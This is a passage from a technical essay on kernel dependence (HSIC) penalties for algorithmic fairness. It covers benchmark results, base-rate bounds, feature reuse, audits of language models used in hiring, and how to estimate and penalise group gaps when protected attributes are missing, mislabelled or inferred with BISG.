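*FairSplit* tries to make this easier by dividing the embedding in two. The output layer uses only the "Fair Space", where training reduces HSIC with the attribute. In the "Sensitive Space", training increases HSIC, so that information about the attribute has somewhere else to go. To assign dimension $j$, the method compares how much its values vary among people with the same outcome, $V_j^{(y)}$, and among people in the same group, $V_j^{(s)}$:

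$$b_j=\frac{V_j^{(s)}}{V_j^{(y)}+V_j^{(s)}}.$$

A dimension goes into the Fair Space if $b_j$, averaged over recent batches, is above 0.5. For example, if the two variances are 1 and 3, $b_j$ is 0.75. The dimension then varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group, which suggests it tracks the outcome more than the attribute.

### Benchmark results since 2023

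Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes and two groups. They compared HSIC on the outputs with the 2012 mutual-information penalty, direct penalties on the gap between groups, and adversarial methods, which train a second network to guess the attribute. They concluded that HSIC had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although it did less well on images. Larger penalty weights generally produced smaller gaps, but the adversarial method was hard to control. The ranking relies on plots that pool many data sets, so it doesn't show how large HSIC's advantage was.

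The benchmark also cast doubt on some popular test datasets. In German Credit, the gap between men and women without the penalty was 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across runs, so a method could appear to halve the gap only because of which records were used for training. The gap in Adult was much steadier, at 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Later comparisons are less favourable to HSIC. When Liu and colleagues tested their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty in 2025, HSIC kept accuracy high but never had the smallest parity gap in their main results for tabular data. With race as the attribute on Adult, HSIC reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.9 points, while the mutual-information penalty reduced it to 1.5. But accuracy was 85.0% with HSIC and 82.1% with mutual information, so the two models are at different points on the trade-off between accuracy and parity. A stronger HSIC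 penalty might have matched the smaller gap.

*FairSplit*, from October 2026, handles this better. For each method, it considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision on validation data, then chose the one with the smallest parity gap. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, across all cut-offs. The parity gap is the difference between the sexes in the share of positive predictions at a cut-off of 0.5. On the CelebA face images the task was to predict whether a celebrity was labelled "attractive", and on Adult it was to predict high income. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

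| Method | CelebA: gap | CelebA: average precision | Adult: gap | Adult: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 | 84.5 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Mutual information on outputs | 25.1 | 80.6 | 3.6 | 74.5 |
| HSIC on outputs | 23.9 | 81.3 | 1.9 | 73.0 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 1.0 | 72.9 |

HSIC on the outputs therefore removed over half the gap on CelebA, with a loss of 3.2 points of average precision, and nine-tenths of it on Adult, with a loss of 3.7 points. FairSplit reduced the gap more on CelebA, but some of its lead may come from the selection rule, because the HSIC model was still about a point above the minimum average precision while FairSplit was almost exactly at it. FairSplit also had four loss weights to tune. On Adult, the difference between HSIC and FairSplit is within the variation across runs, and another method reached 0.7.

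The small gaps on Adult should be read with caution, because FairSplit's predictions cluster just below 0.5. If few people of either sex score above the cut-off, the gap at that cut-off is small almost automatically. At the worst cut-off, the gap was 19.8 points for FairSplit, 11.2 for HSIC on the outputs and 36.6 without a penalty. Averaged over all cut-offs, FairSplit did better than HSIC, with a gap of 2.4 points against 4.1. A lender that might change its cut-off should compare the two methods across the whole range.

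Output penalties also made error rates less equal on Adult. The difference between the sexes in true positive rates rose from 9.3 to 27.8 points with HSIC, and Liu and colleagues found a similar rise, from 8.4 to 18.5. This is expected, because about 30% of men but only 11% of women in the data have high incomes. If a model with a perfect ranking selected the top 20% of each sex, it would find every high-earning woman but only two-thirds of the high-earning men. But on CelebA, the HSIC penalty reduced the difference in true positive rates from 36.8 to 3.3 points, because the unpenalised model's predictions had a larger gap than the labels.

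A further experiment in *FairSplit* helps to explain its advantage on CelebA. Applying HSIC to the whole embedding left a gap of 26.6 points, no better than applying it to the outputs. Dividing the embedding reduced the gap to 22.2 points, and adding the losses for the Sensitive Space reduced it to 18.3.

The same paper tested CelebA with one sex reduced to 5% of the training data. HSIC on the outputs and FairSplit left nearly equal gaps, of 19.4 and 18.2 points. Because the HSIC penalty depends on group size, it would be expected to have a much weaker effect. FairSplit normalises its penalty, which could explain its result, but the HSIC result is harder to explain. It suggests that formulas for squared error are a poor guide to how a given penalty weight will behave in a network.

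### The minimum error when base rates differ

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the groups' recorded outcomes differ. In each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive outcomes by at most the error rate. Getting from one group's outcome rate to the other's therefore means crossing the first group's errors, the parity gap and the second group's errors:

$$\text{base-rate gap}\le \text{error}_1+\text{parity gap}+\text{error}_2.$$

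The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap, a bound that *FairSplit* credits to Zhao and Gordon. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B repay, a model with no parity gap must have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points. A lender with perfect foresight could reach that minimum by approving 70% of each group. It would wrongly reject 10% of all applicants in group A, who would have repaid, and wrongly approve 10% of all applicants in group B, who would default.

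On CelebA the base-rate gap is 40.0 points. The unpenalised model's parity gap is 52.8 points, so the bound doesn't require any loss of accuracy for the first 12.8 points of reduction. One adversarial method reduced the gap to 45.9 points with no loss of average precision. At FairSplit's parity gap of 18.3 points, the error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points, and real models usually make many more errors than this minimum. The bound also measures errors against the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

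*FairSplit* tested the effect of base rates directly. The task was to predict from a photograph whether a person was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. The experiment varied the proportions of men and women who were smiling, while keeping fixed the sample size, the overall share of smiling people, the share of each sex and the method's settings.

| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, no penalty | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss of average precision |
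|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

The loss grew sixfold as the base-rate gap rose from 15 to 45, even though the method removed only about half the parity gap in both cases. A developer can therefore roughly estimate the loss from the training data before fitting a model. A penalty that causes little loss on a benchmark with similar base rates may cause a large one for a lender whose groups have very different repayment records.

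### Reusing the features for another task

Companies often train one network and use its features for several decisions. An output penalty offers little protection when features are reused this way, because it acts through the original output layer, which the developer replaces. In the example with $z_1=u+s$ and $z_2=s$, a new output layer trained on an outcome that differs by group can give $z_2$ a large weight.

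Researchers use probes to find out how much of the attribute remains. A probe is a separate model that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. *FairSplit* reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy in each group, so guessing scores 50% for two groups. The results for sex on Adult were:

| Method | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.7% | 79.1% |
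| HSIC on outputs | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% |

HSIC on the outputs had reduced the parity gap from 19.4 to 1.9 points, but sex was as easy to recover from the features as before. A team told that the original model was fair could bring back much of the gap by training a new output layer on these features. FairSplit made sex harder to recover with a linear layer, but not with a non-linear one, and its theorem on parity covers only linear output layers. On CelebA, even a linear probe recovered sex more easily from the Fair Space (88.2%) than from the unpenalised embedding (85.7%), so FairSplit's smaller gap there cannot come from removing sex from the features.

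Reuse worked better in a test on pretrained image models. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. *FairSplit* kept both fixed and trained a small network with a penalty on top of their features to predict whether a person had high cheekbones. It then fixed that network and trained a new linear layer to predict whether the person was young, without using the protected attribute. Compared with using no penalty at either stage, this reduced the gap between the sexes from 21.4 to 9.1 points with the larger CLIP model, while average precision fell from 96.5 to 93.1. With DINOv2, the gap fell from 23.5 to 9.1 points and average precision fell from 95.2 to 90.9.

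This is good evidence that some of the benefit can survive a change of task. However, the test did not include features trained with HSIC on the outputs, so it doesn't show how much worse those would have done. The CLIP features also still contained information about sex. Across four tasks, a linear probe recovered it from the Fair Space with only 50–64% accuracy, but a non-linear probe reached 89–97%. The safest course is to apply the penalty again when training the new output layer, which requires the attribute for at least some of the new training records. If that is impossible, the developer should probe the features with a model at least as flexible as the new layer and measure the new model's gap directly.

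### Language models that score people from text

Text contains many proxies. A résumé gives a name and usually a school, and its wording may reveal a dialect. Recent studies of language models in hiring mostly examine names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) submitted 24,024 paired postings to each of 14 models, using résumés with names more common among Black or White Americans. The direction of the bias reversed across model generations. One model favoured White-coded names, while others favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A 2004 experiment with human employers found a gap of about 3.2 points in favour of White-coded names.

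Results for sex also vary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies in which models scored women higher, but also one in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on caste in India. One study found that models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names, while another swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. The same paper cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as demographic cues. Small differences between models in these audits may therefore reflect how the researchers asked the question.

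There seems to be no published test of a dependence penalty on a language model that scores job or loan applicants, although the literature is large and may contain one. The nearest work uses other text tasks. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC to remove gender from language models' representations of short biographies, while keeping the information needed to predict the person's profession. It also covers tweets in African-American and Standard American English, where dialect stands in for race.

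Their method alternates between two steps. It first trains a small network to reduce its features' HSIC with the attribute while preserving their dependence on the profession and the original features. It then selects combinations of the new features that have no covariance with the attribute and keep as much useful information as possible. Repeating these steps gradually brought the best non-linear probe close to chance. The best earlier method had left the probe 14 points above chance on biographies represented by a version of BERT, an older language model, that was trained further on the task. The new method removed much more information about the attribute than FairSplit did, though a different probe might still detect some.

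The loss of useful information was smaller with features from the newer Llama and DeepSeek models than with BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the trade-off therefore reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can only be partly right, because if men and women in the data have different professions, predictions that are independent of gender must contain some errors, however good the features are. Akbari and colleagues also found that the trade-off worsened when the sample paired one dialect mostly with happy tweets and the other with sad ones. A company's past hiring decisions could easily be skewed in a similar way.

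Another result on text is less encouraging. When Han and colleagues applied penalties to BERT features of online comments to predict toxicity, changing the penalty weight had no visible effect on the parity gap. The original gaps were small and unstable, so this may reflect the data more than the penalties. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) train one network for the task and another to predict the attribute, and penalise dependence between the two networks' hidden layers using a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. They also cite a 2024 study in which penalties gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than instructions in the prompt.

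A developer could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would take an open model's features for a set of real applications, fit an output layer to recorded outcomes with and without the penalty, and compare the gaps between groups on new applicants. Companies that use a model only through its provider's interface often lack access to the internal features this requires, but they could still apply the penalty to a smaller model that combines the language model's score with other inputs.

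Such an experiment should also swap names, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model adds three points to an applicant's score for a Black-coded name but subtracts an average of three points from Black applicants' scores because of the schools they attended. The two groups' average scores are equal, so a penalty aimed at mean parity is zero. Swapping names would still reveal a three-point effect.

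## When the protected attribute is known for only some people

*Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* assumes that the developer knows the protected attribute of everyone in the training data, but few companies have this information. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, and people often decline to answer when asked. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite a figure of 14% for the share of teenage Meta users who publish complete profiles.

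A developer may know the attribute for only a sample of people, have records of it that contain mistakes, or guess it from names and addresses. In each case, the penalty can reach zero even if a gap remains between the true groups.

### Labels missing at random

Because the penalty needs inputs and attributes but no outcomes, a developer can calculate the prediction error on the $n$ people with a recorded outcome and the penalty on the $m$ people with a known attribute, even if the two sets barely overlap.

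In the Gaussian process prior, only the matrix $HLH$ changes. Let $P$ be the matrix that picks the labelled people out of the full list, and let $H$ and $L$ cover those $m$ people alone. Then

$$\tilde K=\big(K^{-1}+\delta\,P^\top HLH\,P\big)^{-1},\qquad \delta=\frac{\eta n}{\lambda m^2}.$$

Multiplying by $P$ on both sides puts a row and a column of zeros in the matrix for everyone whose attribute is unknown. Take the earlier example of four people with $s=(1,1,0,0)$, and suppose the attribute is missing for the second and fourth:

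$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1&0\\0&0&0&0\\-1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With predictions of 3, 5, 1 and 3, HSIC is 0.25 both for all four people and for the two labelled ones. Keeping the full-sized matrices and entering 0 for a missing attribute puts everyone without a label into the group coded 0, which in this example makes HSIC exactly zero.

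The penalty also affects predictions for people whose protected attribute is unknown. The model is a function of the inputs, so changing its prediction for someone whose attribute is known also changes its predictions for others with similar inputs.

Having fewer labels does not weaken the penalty. For a 0/1 attribute, the made-up measurement of no gap keeps its precision of $\eta n(pq)^2/\lambda$, which does not depend on $m$. But the penalty now closes the gap in a smaller sample. With 500 labelled people in two equal groups and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sample gap estimates the population gap with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If one group makes up 5% of the sample, the standard error is 4.1 points. A flexible model can also close the gap among the labelled people without closing it for anyone else, so the developer should keep some labelled people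 out of training and measure the gap on them.

*FairSplit* tested missing protected-attribute labels on the CelebA face images, with sex as the protected attribute. It deleted sex labels at random, used the images without them only for the prediction error, and kept all settings unchanged. The parity gap was 18.3 points with every label present, 21.8 with 10% missing, 28.0 with 30% missing and 46.5 with 70% missing, compared with 52.8 without any penalty.

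A weaker penalty seems more likely to be the main reason for the increase than a lack of information about sex. CelebA has about 200,000 images, so tens of thousands of labels remain even when 70% are missing. If the code drops the unlabelled images but still divides by the square of the full batch size, the HSIC term falls to 9% of its strength when 70% of labels are missing. Average precision also rose from 80.4 to 84.4, almost matching the unpenalised model's 84.5, as one would expect from a smaller penalty weight. A developer who retuned the weight would probably do better than these figures suggest.

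### When people choose whether to answer

People rarely withhold a protected attribute at random. Wang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who do not state their gender because they expect discrimination in a field dominated by the other gender.

Suppose everyone in group A reports their group, and the model gives them an average score of 70. Half of group B also reports and averages 70, while the other half does not and averages 50. The penalty is zero because the people who reported have the same average in both groups, but the true gap between the groups is 10 points.

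How much damage this does depends on what determines who answers. If answering depends only on group membership, the respondents in each group are still a random sample of that group, so equal averages among respondents imply equal averages overall. If answering depends only on inputs that the developer has recorded, weighting the respondents can correct for it. For example, if a quarter of young applicants and half of older ones answer, each young respondent counts as four people and each older respondent as two. The weighted penalty is still quadratic in the predictions, so the problem still has an exact solution.

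Weighting fails if the decision to answer depends on both the inputs and the group, or on something nobody recorded. It also fails if some kinds of people have no labels. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, report that US health plans can ask new members about their race and ethnicity but cannot get this information for existing members. Weighting the new members' answers cannot make up for the missing data unless new and existing members are alike.

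### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose now that everyone has a label, but each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the person's group and inputs. Clerical errors might be like this. If $\tilde s$ is the recorded attribute and $s$ the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde s\mid s]=(1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon(1-s)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)s.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ has no effect on a covariance, so

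$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\tilde s)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,s),\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(f,\tilde s)=(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(f,s).$$

The errors shrink the penalty, but if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the penalty on the recorded labels is zero exactly when the penalty on the true labels is zero. The same factor applies to the covariance between $s$ and any function of the predictions, so the result also holds for a Gaussian kernel on the predictions, where a penalty of zero means full demographic parity.

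A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can compensate by dividing $\eta$ by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table assumes two equal groups, inputs that determine the true group, a negligible ridge term and a model that does not memorise individual errors.

| Wrong labels | Penalty compared with clean labels | Gap left at η = 36 | η needed to leave 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 36 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 15% | 56 |
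| 30% | 0.16 | 41% | 225 |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | No value works |

The larger weight also amplifies sampling noise. With 30% of labels wrong, the developer needs about six times as many people to estimate the true gap with the same precision. If the error rates differ between groups, with $\varepsilon_0$ in one and $\varepsilon_1$ in the other, the factor becomes $(1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1)^2$. Someone has to check a sample of labels to estimate these rates.

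Random labelling errors distort measurements more when a group is rare. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 10% of labels are wrong, only 32% of the people recorded as members belong to it, and the rest are mislabelled members of the majority. The gap between the recorded groups is then also about 32% of the true gap, so a measured gap of 2 points would suggest a true gap of about 6 points.

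In *FairSplit*'s label tests, wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. Flipping 10% of labels raised the parity gap from 18.3 to 28.3 points, about as much as deleting 30% of them. Flipping 30% raised the gap to 53.1 points and eliminated the method's benefit. The shrinking penalty cannot fully explain this, since a penalty at 16% of its original strength should still reduce the gap somewhat.

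FairSplit is probably more fragile because of how it divides its embedding. It withholds a dimension from the classifier only if that dimension varies less within the recorded groups than among people with the same outcome. Wrong labels mix the groups, so the variation within each group rises towards the total, and the classifier can still use nearly every dimension. An HSIC penalty on the outputs has no such step and might cope better, particularly with a larger weight, but the experiment did not test this.

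### Guessing the most likely group

Analysts who have no labels often infer them from surnames and addresses with BISG, which uses the formula

$$P(r\mid \text{surname},\text{area})=\frac{P(r\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid r')}.$$

Here $P(r\mid\text{surname})$ usually comes from census tables, and $P(\text{area}\mid r)$ is the share of group $r$ that lives in the area. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by the share of the group with the person's first name. Health researchers developed BISG in 2008, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it in a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

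The result is a probability for each group. Many analysts then give each person a hard label, the most likely group. These labels are often fairly accurate, but their errors are not random, because everyone with the same surname and address gets the same label. The argument for random errors therefore does not apply.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Four kinds of applicant are equally common:

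| Kind of applicant | Probability that s = 1 | Most likely label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Half the people labelled 0 get a prediction of 1, and so do half the people labelled 1. Predictions and labels are independent, so HSIC is zero with any kernels. For the true groups, the averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid s=1]=\frac{0.4+0.9}{0.1+0.4+0.6+0.9}=0.65,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f\mid s=0]=\frac{0.6+0.1}{0.9+0.6+0.4+0.1}=0.35.$$

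The true gap is 0.30, even though 75% of the labels are correct. If the same proportion of errors had been random, a zero penalty would have meant a zero gap. Here the errors are correlated with the predictions. Among people labelled 0, the label is wrong for 40% of those with a prediction of 1 and 10% of those with a prediction of 0.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) use their own counterexamples in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* to prove that predictions can be independent of the most likely label without being independent of the true attribute. They suspect that specialists already knew this, but could not find a reference. They also show that the problem remains if a developer trains a fair model on the true attribute but gives it the most likely label when the model is used. In their example, such a model gives scores in the upper half of the range to half of one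 group but only a quarter of the other.

Hard labels can also mislead an auditor about the size of a gap. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. Labelling each resident with the neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 100 points. When they inferred race from location alone in real mortgage applications, hard labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on how certain the analyst had to be before assigning a label.

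### The North Carolina audit study

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested hard labels on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral register records voters' self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, with a standard car and a clean driving record. They compared the premium gaps between groups defined by reported race with the gaps between groups defined by BIFSG label.

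About 81% of the labels were correct. Xin and colleagues give an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but their counts show that this is the share of people labelled Black who reported being Black. Of the voters who reported being Black, BIFSG labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as White.

The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars a month. For the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race and then compared the BIFSG groups. This isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

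| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

Mixing groups through wrong labels would alone shrink every gap, much as random errors do. White voters labelled as a minority lower that minority's average premium, and minority voters labelled White raise the White average. But with the actual premiums, the labels overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated it for Hispanic voters by 6%. After adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger by label ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

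The likely cause is geography, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that is common where they live. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number implied by the statewide proportion, the labels' overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (The printed definition of this measure has the opposite sign, but the totals show that this direction is correct.) The labels therefore partly reflect neighbourhood, which also affects premiums.

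The study is a severe test because premiums in these data can differ only by ZIP code, age and gender. Prices that also reflected individual driving records might be less closely tied to the labelling errors. Still, the study shows that a developer who knows only that the labels are 81% accurate cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. A penalty trained on such labels would be based on the wrong gap for each group. Xin and colleagues recommend treating these tests as a diagnostic and suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real data on race and run the comparison.

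### Using probabilities instead

A soft label keeps the probability instead of rounding it. In the example with four kinds of applicant, the covariance between predictions and probabilities is 0.075. Dividing it by $pq=0.25$ gives the correct gap of 0.30.

To see when this works, let $z$ be the information behind the probability, and let $e(z)=\mathbb{E}[s\mid z]$ be the probability itself. The attribute equals the probability plus an error, $s=e(z)+(s-e(z))$, and the error averages zero for every value of $z$. Therefore

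$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,e(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(s-e(z))\big]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,\mathbb{E}[s\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,s\mid z)\big].$$

The developer can compute the covariance with the probabilities, but can't measure the average covariance within each value of $z$ without the true attribute.

The hidden part disappears if $z$ includes every input to the model, because fixing the inputs fixes the prediction, and a constant has no covariance with anything. A penalty on calibrated probabilities given such a $z$ then has the same population value as a penalty on the true attribute. The same argument applies to any function of the predictions, so it also covers demographic parity if the developer uses a Gaussian kernel on the predictions and a linear kernel on the probabilities. Including extra information in $z$, such as a surname that the model does not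 use, does no harm and can make the probabilities sharper.

BISG generally fails this condition because lending models use more than surnames and addresses. Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, group A makes up 70% of one and 30% of the other, and surnames carry no information. The average score is 60 in both neighbourhoods, so the penalty on the BISG probabilities is zero. But the model also uses income, and within each neighbourhood members of A score 10 points higher than members of B. The true gap between the groups is 8.4 points, all of it in the hidden part.

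The hidden part can also have the opposite sign. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, although A has the higher approval rate overall because more of its members live in the rich one:

| Neighbourhood | Share of A | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Poor | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The true gap is 10 points in favour of A. The estimate is 18 points with soft labels and 46 with hard labels. But on the real mortgage data, soft labels tended to understate the gap.

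The developer needs probabilities of group membership that are correct given all the model's inputs. BISG could still miss the whole gap, as in the income example, even if it were perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 70% of people with a probability of 0.7 belonged to the group. To get the right probabilities, the developer has to fit a separate model that predicts the attribute from the same inputs, using a representative sample of people whose attribute is known, even if their outcomes are not.

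That is the same sample the developer would need to compute the penalty on labelled people alone, but the two approaches can be combined. Let $\hat e_i$ be the estimated probability for each of $N$ people whose inputs are known, and let $r_i=s_i-\hat e_i$ be its error for each of the $m$ labelled people. The covariance between predictions and attribute is approximately

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat e_i-\bar e)f_i+\frac1m\sum_{\text{labelled}}(r_i-\bar r)f_i.$$

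The first sum uses everyone, and the second corrects it for errors in the probabilities. If the labels are missing at random, the estimate is right on average even when the probabilities are poor, and when they are good it is less noisy than an estimate from the labelled people alone. The developer should estimate the probabilities on different people from those used in the correction. $C$ is a weighted sum of predictions, so a penalty of $\eta C^2$ keeps the exact solution and the Gaussian process prior.

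A developer who reports a gap should divide the covariance between the predictions and the probabilities by $pq$, where $p$ is the average probability and $q = 1 - p$, rather than regress the predictions on the probabilities. In the example with four kinds of applicant, the regression would give a gap of 0.88 instead of 0.30. A Gaussian kernel on the probabilities is stricter than parity, because it penalises any relation between the prediction and the probability, including relations that cancel out when the true groups are compared.

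FAUST, a method by Generali Lince and colleagues, uses group probabilities based on all the inputs to adjust the predictions of an existing model. It pairs people who are more likely to belong to one group with people who are more likely to belong to the other, then moves the two predictions in each pair towards each other. On records of 20,649 law students and on the data about crime in US communities, it matched or beat two existing methods that also do without the attribute at prediction time. Applying a standard correction to guessed hard labels gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. FAUST handles only two groups, and the comparison did not include an HSIC penalty.

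### When nobody recorded the attribute

A company may have no labels for the protected attribute, only its own records and an outside source, such as the census, that links surnames and addresses to race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the two sources together generally cannot determine the gap between groups, however many records they contain. Any single estimate depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. They recommend reporting the full range of gaps consistent with both sources.

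For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can calculate the range with simple arithmetic. In the rich neighbourhood from the last example, 70% of residents belong to A and the lender approves 73% of residents. These shares add up to 143%, so at least 43% of residents must be approved members of A, and at most 70% can be. In the poor neighbourhood, 30% of residents belong to A and the lender approves 27%, so approved members of A make up between 0% and 27% of residents. Combining the neighbourhoods gives a gap between −14 and +94 points. This range includes the true gap of 10 points, but it also includes gaps in both directions, so an auditor could not tell which group the lender favours.

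The range narrows when surname and address predict group membership more accurately. If A made up 95% of one neighbourhood and 5% of the other, with the same approval rates, the gap would have to lie between 36 and 56 points. The range also narrows when surname and address nearly determine the decision. For the lender that approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, it shrinks to a single value, 40 points, because the hidden part of the covariance is zero. In case studies of mortgage lending and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues found that stronger proxies and mild extra assumptions each narrowed the range. A range that excludes zero is good evidence of a disparity, as long as the auditor also allows for sampling error and the census figures hold for applicants.

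Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested ranges of this kind in 25,000 simulated audits, and the range contained the true value every time. They also suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate, because its average error was close to zero. This suggestion is much less convincing. The errors had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the estimate for a single company could be badly wrong. Positive and negative errors may also have cancelled out only because the simulations drew populations and models at random. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

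A developer can still train a model in this situation by penalising the covariance with the BISG probabilities and putting a limit on the rest. Since a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations,

$$|\text{group gap}|\le\frac{1}{pq}\Big(\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f,e)\big|+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sd}(f\mid z)\sqrt{e(1-e)}\,\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the penalty has reduced the covariance between the scores and the probabilities to zero, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among people with the same surname and address. If the two groups are equal in size, the true gap between them could be as large as 18 points when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, but no larger than 9 when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

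Some methods don't need the protected attribute and try to improve results for whichever people the model serves worst. Wang and colleagues warn that these may simply be the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict, so such methods don't guarantee fairness by race or sex.

The table shows what each kind of data can support in a large sample with a linear kernel on the predictions. "No gap" means that the true groups have equal average predictions.

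| What the developer has | What to do | What a zero penalty guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Labels missing at random | Compute the penalty on labelled people | No gap |
| Labels only for people who chose to answer | Weight respondents by their inputs | No gap if, given the recorded inputs, answering is unrelated to the group and every kind of person sometimes answers |
| Labels wrong at random, at a rate ε below 50% | Divide η by (1 − 2ε)² | No gap |
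| Hard labels from names and addresses | Use the probabilities instead | Nothing about the true groups |
| Probabilities based on all the model's inputs | Use them as the attribute, with a linear kernel | No gap if the probabilities are correct given those inputs |
| BISG probabilities | Penalise them and calculate the limit on the hidden part | A gap no larger than the limit, if the probabilities are correct for the applicants |
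| Attribute never recorded, but outside data link it to some inputs | Report the range of possible gaps | No single figure, but the true gap lies in the range if the outside data fit the applicants |
| Attribute never recorded and no outside data | Collect labels for a sample | Nothing, because there is no penalty to compute |

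## What the penalty does with proxies left in the inputs

A developer who can't use the protected attribute for prediction usually leaves its proxies in the inputs and relies on the penalty to control their effect. The penalty doesn't stop the model from using the proxies. It can even lead the model to give weight to an input it would otherwise ignore, because that input helps to cancel the gap in predictions between groups.

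### Two proxies that cancel

Let the attribute $s$ be +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The model has two inputs,

$$x_1=s+u,\qquad x_2=s+v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of $s$ and of each other. The outcome is $x_1$ itself, so $x_2$ is irrelevant to anyone who knows $x_1$. For a linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the mean squared error plus the penalty $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)^2$ is

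$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+(1-w_1)^2+w_2^2+\eta\,(w_1+w_2)^2.$$

The first three terms are the errors that come from $s$, $u$ and $v$. Minimising the whole expression gives these models, with two alternatives for comparison:

| Model | Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Group gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| η = 1.5 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |
| η = 13.5 | 0.55, −0.45 | 0.2 | 1.215 |
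| Limit as η grows | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both proxies dropped | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribute used openly, $x_1-s$ | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

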